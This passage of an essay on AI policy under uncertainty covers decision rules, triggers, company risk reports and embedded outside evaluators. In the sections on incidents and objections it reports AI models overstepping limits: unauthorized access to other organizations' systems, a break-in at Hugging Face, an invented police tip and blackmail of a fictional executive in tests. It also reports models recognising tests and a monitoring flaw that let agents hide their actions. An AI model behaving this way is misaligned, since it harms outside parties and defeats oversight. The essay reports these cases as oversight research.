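$$\text{proceed: } 10 - 110p \qquad \text{pace: } 7.5 - 27.5p \qquad \text{halt: } 0.$$

Pacing has the highest expected score when $p$ is between about 3% and 27%. The government should proceed if $p$ is lower and halt if it is higher. At 10%, the dangerous world is the least likely of the three, so a planner who prepares only for the most likely future would proceed. Proceeding would have an expected score of −1, compared with 4.75 for pacing.

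The statistician Abraham Wald proposed that people who do not know the probabilities should choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Economists call this rule maximin. The worst scores here are −100, −20 and 0, so the government halts. But Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, also showed that, under fairly general conditions, maximin leads to the same choice as averaging the results using the least favourable probabilities. In this example, it gives the same answer as believing that the chance of the dangerous world is above 27%. A government that adopts maximin is therefore still acting on a forecast, a pessimistic one that it never has to defend.

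Maximin has an awkward feature. If some catastrophe would happen under every policy, tiny differences within that catastrophe settle the whole choice. Leonard Savage's alternative, from 1951, was to minimize the largest regret. The regret of a policy in a given world is the gap between its score and the best score available there:

$$\text{regret}(c, s) = \max_{d} w(d, s) - w(c, s)$$

Here $w(c, s)$ is the score of policy $c$ in world $s$, and $d$ ranges over all the available policies. Proceeding has a regret of 100 in the dangerous world. Pacing has regrets of 2, 3 and 20, and halting has regrets of 10, 10 and 0. Halting has the smallest maximum regret, 10, so in this case Savage's rule agrees with Wald's.

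### A halt that leaks

All of this assumes a halt stops development everywhere. If companies abroad carried on, halting at home would score, say, −50 in the dangerous world.

| Policy | Worst score, halt holds | Largest regret, halt holds | Worst score, halt leaks | Largest regret, halt leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | 100 | −100 | 80 |
| Pace | −20 | 20 | −20 | 3 |
| Halt | 0 | 10 | −50 | 30 |

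Under both rules the government should now pace. Proceeding still has the highest expected value when the dangerous world is less likely than about 3%, but the halt never does, even if danger is certain, because pacing beats the leaking halt in all three worlds in the table. As Manski notes, nearly everyone who studies decisions accepts that nobody should choose an option that another option beats in every world.

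A smaller leak would also be enough to favour pacing over the halt. Minimizing regret favours pacing once the halt's score in the dangerous world drops below −10, and maximin does so once it drops below −20.

A government may not know whether a halt would hold. Even if it puts the chance of the dangerous world at 40%, well above the 27% threshold, halting has the higher expected value only if the halt has more than an 82.5% chance of holding. The choice therefore depends as much on whether a halt would hold as on the forecast. Two ministers who agree exactly about the danger could reasonably vote in opposite ways because one trusts foreign governments more.

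### Where the rules go wrong

Public bodies like rules that need no probabilities, because they offer a clear procedure that nobody can accuse of favouritism. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) studied the use of such rules in planning projects such as power stations. They found that planners who use them often replace an arbitrary set of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

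The invented table shows how easily this happens. We could add a fourth world in which a pandemic breaks out and AI could have designed the vaccine, with proceeding scoring 10, pacing 5 and halting −40. Maximin and minimax regret would then both favour pacing, even if the halt would hold. Imagining one more world would have changed the recommendation, though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

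Another weakness of regret is that it can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose a reckless policy called "sprint" is added to the original example and scores 30, 10 and −200 in the three worlds. Its largest regret is 200, so no one would pick it. But because it scores 30 in the slow world, adding it raises the halt's largest regret to 30 and pacing's to only 22, and the government switches from halting to pacing. A company that wanted to avoid a halt could cause this switch by submitting a plan it had no wish to carry out. Anderson and Zachary warn that bidders can game real planning decisions in this way.

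Expected value avoids these problems but needs a probability, and the published ones fall on both sides of the 3% threshold. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the sceptics' median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse without recovery, was 0.12%. The worried group's was 20%. With the invented scores, a government that believed the sceptics would proceed and one that believed the worried group would pace. (The comparison is rough, since a world could be dangerous without ending in extinction.)

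One of the sceptics argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. This is right if the disaster is large enough and pacing prevents nearly all of it. If the score for proceeding in the dangerous world is −1,000 instead of −100, and the score for pacing stays at −20, pacing has the highest expected value at any probability from about 0.25% to 27%. If pacing prevented less and scored −200, a government should pace at 1% and halt at 25%. People who think the exact probability hardly matters are usually assuming that a precaution with little downside will work.

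### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes looked for a policy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and by several measures of success, instead of looking for the best policy. They called this robust decision making. Analysts list the available actions, the factors outside anyone's control, the measures of success and the possible links between them. A computer then generates many futures from the list and searches for those in which a proposed policy fails. People revise the policy and search again.

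The RAND researchers advise including futures even when they seem implausible, because an impossible scenario does little harm and can be removed later, while omitting an important one may ruin the analysis. In their demonstration, on economic growth and the environment, the policy that held up set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted its measures every year to meet them, within a limit on cost. The researchers then asked a group of colleagues to invent surprises and tested the policy against those too. This gave decision makers a list of futures in which the policy would still fail, so they could consider whether to accept the risk.

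Applied to the invented table, the search would quickly find pacing's score of −20 in the dangerous world. An analyst might then add an alarm, a test that detects the dangerous world in time with probability $c$, after which everyone stops and the score is 0. Ignoring false alarms, pacing now scores $-20(1-c)$ on average in the dangerous world, and its largest regret is smaller than the halt's if the alarm works more than half the time. Going slowly therefore lets a government rely on a weaker alarm than it could at full speed, where the alarm must work more than 90% of the time to keep the largest regret below the halt's.

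People who use robust decision making must still judge what "reasonably well" means, and not everyone wants robustness. One example from RAND is entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal for great wealth and may see a missed opportunity as the real failure. Some of the people who now decide when to train a frontier model fit that description.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Robust policies usually change as information comes in. This works only if the information arrives while change is still possible, and David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology, doubted that it would arrive in time. He argued in 1980 that people can easily control a technology early in its life but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time they do, control has become "costly and slow".

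Suppose the dangerous world in the invented table has a 10% chance. A government that could learn which world it was in before choosing would proceed in the two good worlds and halt in the bad one, for an expected score of 9. Without that knowledge, its best choice is to pace, for an expected score of 4.75. Knowing in time therefore adds 4.25 points, almost as much as pacing scores on its own. The gain may be very small if the government learns only after companies, hospitals and armies have come to depend on the machines.

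Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people often quote Collingridge's dilemma but leave out the remedies he proposed. He wanted societies to keep several technologies available so that they never depended on one, and to prefer many small units to a few huge ones. He also preferred choices with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they prove mistaken. Above all, he wanted people to discover and correct errors quickly and cheaply.

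Some choices about AI are much easier to reverse than others. A company that offers a model through its own website can withdraw it the same day, but it cannot recall the trained parameters once it has published them, so keeping options open favours waiting before publication. A hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations can go back to its old system as long as it still employs people who know how that system worked.

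Keeping options open costs money, because big uniform systems are often cheaper to run. Competition also discourages it, since rivals tend to race along the same path instead of exploring others. Collingridge described a trap in the energy industry that he called the hedging circle, in which planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, and demand then grows because consumers adjust to the plentiful supply. Data centres could follow the same pattern. A company that builds for a forecast boom has a strong incentive to cut prices until customers fill the machines, which will make the forecast look correct.

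Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to share in decisions about it, but Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify those people beforehand or how they would get any influence over powerful companies.

### Triggers, review dates and reversible steps

A trigger is an observation that, by prior agreement, requires someone to take a specific action. For example, a developer might commit to stop training a model if it copies itself to an outside computer during a test, and to resume only after an outside evaluator agrees. A promise to "respond appropriately to new evidence" contains no trigger, because it specifies neither the evidence nor the response. People who disagree about the future can still agree on a rule with a trigger, because those who think the event will never happen expect to lose nothing by promising to act on it.

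The best triggers would change the minds of people on both sides. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its two groups which events before 2030 would most alter their estimates. One of the strongest for both was a finding by METR or a similar body that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. To show how much an informative question can matter, the institute describes a sceptic whose estimate would rise from 1% to 3.37% if the event in question happened and fall to 0.41% if it did not. In the invented table, that rise would move the sceptic from proceeding to pacing. But even the best question the groups found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

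Triggers can also relax a rule. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a "safety valve" for climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too high. A law on AI could lighten its testing requirements if harder and harder tests found nothing for several years, which would give companies a reason to want good tests.

Triggers can fail because nobody notices they have been met. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, testers who make twenty attempts have a 12% chance of seeing no success. Some measurements are also too imprecise to act on. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was so wide that if a law had set a trigger at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had reached it.

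Time passes between tests, too. If an ability doubles every $d$ months, and $g$ months can go by between one test and the action that follows the next, the trigger $T$ has to sit well below the dangerous level $D$:

$$T = \frac{D}{2^{g/d}}$$

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, an AI's time horizon can more than triple during a six-month gap before anyone acts. If the danger begins at a time horizon of 100 hours, the trigger should therefore be set at about 31 hours. A missing test should also count as a failed one, because otherwise a company can avoid the trigger by not testing.

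Other triggers fail because someone redefines them when a model reaches them. By then the company has paid for the model and customers are waiting for it. The original threshold was usually crude, so there will also be a reasonable argument for changing it. Even forecasters with no product to sell change their thresholds substantially, as Kokotajlo did with his standard for an automated coder. The meaning of a term can also shift. Trump's September order defines "Super Intelligence" so broadly that a spam filter would set off a trigger that used the term. To limit such changes, an outside body could control the definition, and any revision could apply only to the next model.

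A trigger may also measure the wrong thing. A limit based on MMLU scores would have become useless once those scores levelled off. In the 1930s, Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings led to a wrong threshold for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge named the wider problem of a few experts dominating a field after Kehoe. Using several measures, chosen by people who disagree with one another, would give some protection.

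Review dates help with dangers that nobody thought to measure. If a rule lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it, legislators have a reason to reconsider it. But they may renew it without reading it, or let it lapse because lobbyists have distracted them. Two years may also be too long. If technology moved ten times as fast as it does now, twenty years' worth of change at today's pace would happen between reviews.

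A reversible step can become hard to reverse without anyone noticing. A tax office that lets an AI agent process returns can easily switch it off in the first month. Five years later the law still allows this, but the staff who knew how to do the work have retired. A ministry could guard against this by switching the agent off for a week each year to see whether the office can still process returns without it.

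### Resilience or prevention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think governments should avoid policies that work only if one forecast is right. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world over decades, because organizations adopt new methods slowly whatever laboratories achieve. They favour resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Measures to build it include better defences for software and infrastructure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical knowledge in government.

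"AI as Normal Technology" opposes policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands for safety's sake. If everyone depends on two or three suppliers, a flaw in one model affects a large part of the economy, and the suppliers gain power. The paper concludes that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. On this view, a halt should score below 0 in the first two worlds of the invented table.

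The usual reply is that resilience comes too late for some losses. Societies learn to cope with floods by surviving them, but they cannot learn that way from extinction, or from a dictatorship whose machines make revolt impossible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add that there may be no time to learn even from mistakes that people survive. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people went on thinking at their present speed. They calculate that if the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

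Each side is right about different harms. Trial and error is a good way to handle fraud, bad medical advice and lost jobs, because a society can see the damage and change course. When the harm is irreversible, a society has to rely mainly on prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their opponents are too quick to call losses irreversible, and that a world authority set up to prevent such a loss might itself be impossible to remove. Those objections give societies good reason to prefer preventive measures that expire, but little reason to go without any.

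People also disagree less about policy than about the future. "AI 2027" forecasts something close to the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, yet in November 2025 the two sides published a list of views they share. They agreed that very powerful general AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology, that companies should be more transparent, and that governments need the capacity to follow what the industry is doing. Measures like these are worth having in all three of the invented worlds, and a government can start on them without settling who is right.

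### Which preparations can wait

A government cannot prepare for everything at once, so it needs to know which tasks can safely wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers could take over some problems, but they list several reasons why others cannot wait. They reject the view, held by some people who expect superintelligence, that almost all tasks can be postponed because aligned machines will solve the remaining problems and nothing else will matter if the machines are misaligned.

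Some problems will arrive before superintelligent advisers are available to help. A model need not be superintelligent to help an amateur make a biological weapon, so defences against it have to come first. Other preparations, such as building laboratories, training inspectors or amending a constitution, take years however good the advice is. Early decisions also set precedents. If courts and companies spend ten years treating digital minds as property, owners will resist any later change.

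Nobody yet knows which company or country will lead in developing superintelligent machines, so each has some reason to agree now that the winner should share its power and wealth. Philosophers call this deciding behind a veil of ignorance, because no party knows its own future position. Once one party is clearly ahead, it has little to gain from such an agreement, and the chance to make one disappears.

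A problem can wait if it will arise late, needs no long preparation and will be no harder to solve later. The detailed safety code for a household robot that nobody has designed can probably wait. A legislature that wrote one today would be guessing, and manufacturers might later have to design their robots around its mistakes.

A government can also change how much it can postpone. It could encourage the early development of tools that help people reason, negotiate and check claims, so that good advice arrives before the hardest decisions. It could also remove rules that needlessly stop its own officials from using such tools. During the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator had to give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting on vaccines, and it held the meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results. Faster advice would not have shortened the notice period,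 so someone would have had to change the rules before the pandemic.

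## Finding out what the machines can do and what their owners are doing

A trigger has no effect if nobody outside the company can see that a model has met it. Often nobody can, because no customer has used the strongest models. The Indian Express reported that by October 2026 Anthropic had trained three models more capable than anything on sale, known in public only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

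In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains why unreleased models matter when measuring progress. Someone who plots only released models can argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included. A government that read every public figure correctly that autumn could still have misjudged how fast the technology was moving.

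### What the companies publish

When a developer launches a model, it publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. A risk report covers a company's models together, including some that only its own staff use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a first attempt at one. Anthropic's policy now calls for a report every three to six months. But Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can rewrite that policy at any time and promises only to work towards regular outside review.

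Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. Its chapter on misalignment rests its argument on eight claims, so a reader who disagrees can at least see which claim to dispute. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

In the same document, Anthropic admits that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations there. A setting meant for Anthropic's own staff had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the company's monitoring missed these conversations. Anthropic later searched them with an AI model, which flagged 1,197 as suspicious, and found no clear malicious use. The Russian site iXBT summarized the admission in *Anthropic 11 месяцев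 принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026).

Outsiders would probably never have discovered this, which is a good argument for risk reports. But it also shows why relying on them is a mistake, since a company can report only what it has thought to look for. Anthropic's February report came out while the gap was still open and did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

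A company's report can also leave things out. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the August report's honesty. The model concluded that the report was mostly candid but omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it, so the public knows that the incident happened but not what it was.

### Tests by outsiders before release

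The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, received early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Its experts found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the episode as a success for cooperation, and the company did learn of flaws it had missed. But the team had used its early access mainly to learn how the system worked, and it attacked the released version, which customers were already using.

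Testing at launch also misses the months when a company uses a model internally. METR argued in January 2025 that such testing is not an adequate way to manage risk, since a model can be dangerous before its public release. A year later, METR ran a broader pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing from the report that was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

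Evaluators get this access through contracts, some of which forbid them to publish confidential information without the company's consent. Reuters saw one such contract and described it in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deepest outside study so far concerned a threshold set by Anthropic, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In May, METR said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with badly chosen questions. Anthropic wrote in August that it had not reached the threshold.

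From mid-August to late October, METR examined internal test scores, computing budgets, records of how training methods had improved, and surveys of staff. It interviewed about fifteen key employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

The main public evidence is a graph of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many test results. METR compared the slope of the line before and after October 2025:

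$$\frac{\text{index points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{index points gained per year before}} \approx 1.9$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also drew on evidence that readers cannot see, and judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in a podcast episode on the study. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. The timing is consistent with this, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

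Interviews supported the same conclusion, but they are weak evidence. Staff who used the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, but measured progress had only doubled. Much of their extra output may not improve models, or they may have overestimated it. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

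The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the graph because Mythos came from a much larger training run, and large runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. He argued that, after allowing for this jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that Anthropic had redacted all of the analysis except the scores, and that the scores were never METR's main reason.

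Shlegeris may be right, but outsiders cannot check. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made the work harder to verify. He said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster.

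The second reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for acceleration would make the danger worse. But readers cannot tell which cuts protect the public and which protect a company that was about to sell shares. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give officials the full text without giving it to competitors.

Anthropic said publicly in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The statement was literally true, but readers would not have guessed how close the figure was to 2, and the interval around it was too wide to tell which side of 2 the company was on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but considered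 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold.

### A low risk, poorly demonstrated

METR had reviewed a different chapter of the August report a few weeks earlier, using only Anthropic's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

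If a model is safe because it is weak, the next model needs a new safety argument, since it may be stronger. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing. If a company leaves a harsh verdict intact but cuts most of the evidence from a study of its research methods, it is probably more worried about its secrets than its reputation.

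### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators and let them publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. But Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

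Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them. OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz collects the terms of those agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
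|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and the company's practices | An agreed question or training run for each assessor |
| Access | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and researchers |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | The internal messaging system, and staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance |
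| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Publication | No veto, and METR may dispute cuts in public | After redaction; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better for the public, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic's newer evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish. METR's terms may not prevent another dispute like November's. The study behind that dispute predated the terms, but Anthropic still regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets.

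OpenAI's assessors have little time. Apollo has four months and Transluce has six weeks. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, which would lengthen the time between a test and any action on its result.

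Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI has already given outsiders some access. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The two groups delivered a 61-page report but could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports.

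### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank does not choose its examiners. Examiners can demand documents, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to change, so they can be useful even if they keep most of their findings secret. METR has no such powers and relies almost entirely on publishing what it finds, so each redaction weakens it more than it would weaken an examiner.

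Even examiners with legal powers have often failed. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described staff who deferred to the banks, and one person he interviewed said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

A Senate inquiry found in 2011 that examiners at Washington Mutual had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies in five years, but their agency never took public enforcement action over the bank's lending. The bank's fees provided 12 to 15% of the agency's income. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in 2023.

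METR takes no company money, so it avoids the problem of fees, but it is more exposed to the capture that Beim described. Its team at Anthropic is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets, but it also keeps the work from the people most likely to notice if the team had grown too friendly with Anthropic. Replacing a few members every year would help. It would be harder for METR to prevent a failure like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, because someone else has to be obliged to act on its warnings.

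### Reports of incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation but connected them to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases with AI agents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

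Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for incidents. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents, with $m$ in common, the likely total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its second found four, including the same three. This overlap gives an estimated total of four, which would mean that none were missed. But the estimate assumes the searches were independent, and they hardly were. Anthropic designed both and relied on AI for both, so both could have missed an incident that its models tend to overlook. A search by an outside team with its own tools would make the estimate far more convincing.

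Any count of incidents also depends on what qualifies as one. In October Anthropic described a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 found a web page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, which went into a spam folder, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Some companies would not have counted that as an incident. OpenAI's best-known case is its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

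Laws can require companies to report serious accidents, but near misses are more common, and people can learn almost as much from them. American aviation has collected reports of near misses since 1976. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. A similar system for AI would need an organization to receive the reports that neither prosecutes the companies nor competes with them.

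### Staff who speak out

Employees notice things that no evaluator has thought to ask about. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz notes that Robinson's worries are mostly about ordinary harms, so readers don't need to believe in superintelligence to take them seriously. Robinson blames culture more than missing rules, and outsiders have little chance of seeing a company's culture by reading its safety reports.

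Testimony of this kind is limited because one person sees only part of a company, may have a grievance, and has knowledge that becomes more outdated each month after leaving. But companies have worked to prevent such testimony. Until May 2024, OpenAI's terms required former employees to stay silent and allowed the company to take back their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

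Companies can also discourage staff from talking to outside assessors by firing people. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the firings were justified, OpenAI employees will remember them when they talk to assessors.

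Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but building a dangerous model may not break any law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, therefore also covers reports of catastrophic danger. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, but not an ordinary engineer who notices something odd. It covers disclosures to state and federal authorities and to superiors, but does not mention nonprofit evaluators. A company that wants its embedded evaluators to succeed could extend the protection to them in its contracts.

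### Objections and replies

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics compare private evaluators to accountants who audit the firms that hire them, and want governments to do the job. This concern is weaker for METR, which does not depend on company money and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Its record also helps, since Anthropic invited it back after the critical review in May. But companies still choose their evaluators, and other evaluators have closer ties to them. OpenAI, for example, reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A government could use the same expertise but choose the evaluators itself, so that they would not depend on companies to invite them.

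Companies complain in turn that evaluators are a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. That risk justifies requiring evaluators to use company laptops and work in locked rooms, but it hardly justifies forbidding them to say that a passage is missing.

Another objection is that models may recognise tests and behave better during them. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs of one test. Several later models never did so in the original version of the test, but Anthropic cautioned that they might have known about it. Evaluators can respond by studying records of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Apollo is to examine whether models have tried to subvert controls during OpenAI's internal use, which a test at launch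 cannot show.

Companies can also write one safety policy for the law and another for themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticized Anthropic for keeping a "compliance framework" that is weaker than its own safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. In defense of this practice, lawyers will probably never let a company promise a regulator more than it is sure to deliver, so a strict law would probably discourage ambitious voluntary policies. But that means regulators should judge a company by the weaker document, since nobody can enforce the other.

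### Signs that the system is failing

An outsider who cannot see inside a company can still watch how its information changes from one report to the next.

- The number of reported incidents falls while the company uses more agents, and it does not say how many records it searched. Finding four incidents in 481 million transcripts is informative. "No major incidents" is not.

- A company changes a threshold in the same document that tells readers it has not crossed it. Anthropic's August report revised its thresholds for both automated research and biological weapons. Readers should ask for the result under the old definition as well.

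- Investors learn something that the safety report left vague. Securities law punishes misleading statements, so a stock market filing may be the more careful document.

- Evaluators stop being able to say what is missing. A heavily redacted report that admits its conclusions rest on hidden evidence is more useful than a smooth summary with no mention of cuts.

- Serious problems come to light only through outsiders, lawsuits or resignations. Every company will miss some, but one whose own searches never find anything first is either not looking or not telling.

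- An evaluator publishes harsh findings and then gets a narrower contract, or the employees who helped it lose their jobs. This can happen once for innocent reasons. If it happens again, other evaluators will have learned what to leave out.

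## Checking work that people cannot follow

An evaluator who can open every file in a company may still be unable to tell whether a machine's work is good, because the work may be too long or too difficult to follow. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is both. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of code and that an ordinary written version would fill about 60,000 pages. Alpöge admits that he does not fully understand some of its methods.

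Within a day, mathematicians were sure the proof was correct, though none of them had read it. They could be sure because it is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis to make sure it meant what mathematicians mean by it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

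Only vetting the statement required much human judgment. People had written the statement, which appears in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before anyone had a proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reported that Andrew Sutherland confirmed that the proof did not simply assume its conclusion, and that he ran two independent checkers, which accepted it in about 28 minutes and about three minutes.

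Suppose a finance minister asks a superintelligent machine for a budget. It recommends cutting pensions by 2% and doubling spending on ports, and gives 60,000 pages of reasons. A computer can confirm that the sums add up, but it cannot check the rest, because nobody has written down what makes a budget correct. A foreign minister who asked for a treaty would face the same problem.

### What makes work checkable

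People can often supervise work they do not understand if they can check it against a formal standard, measure its outcome quickly, or undo it easily.

| Work | Formal standard | Fast, measurable outcome | Cheap reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
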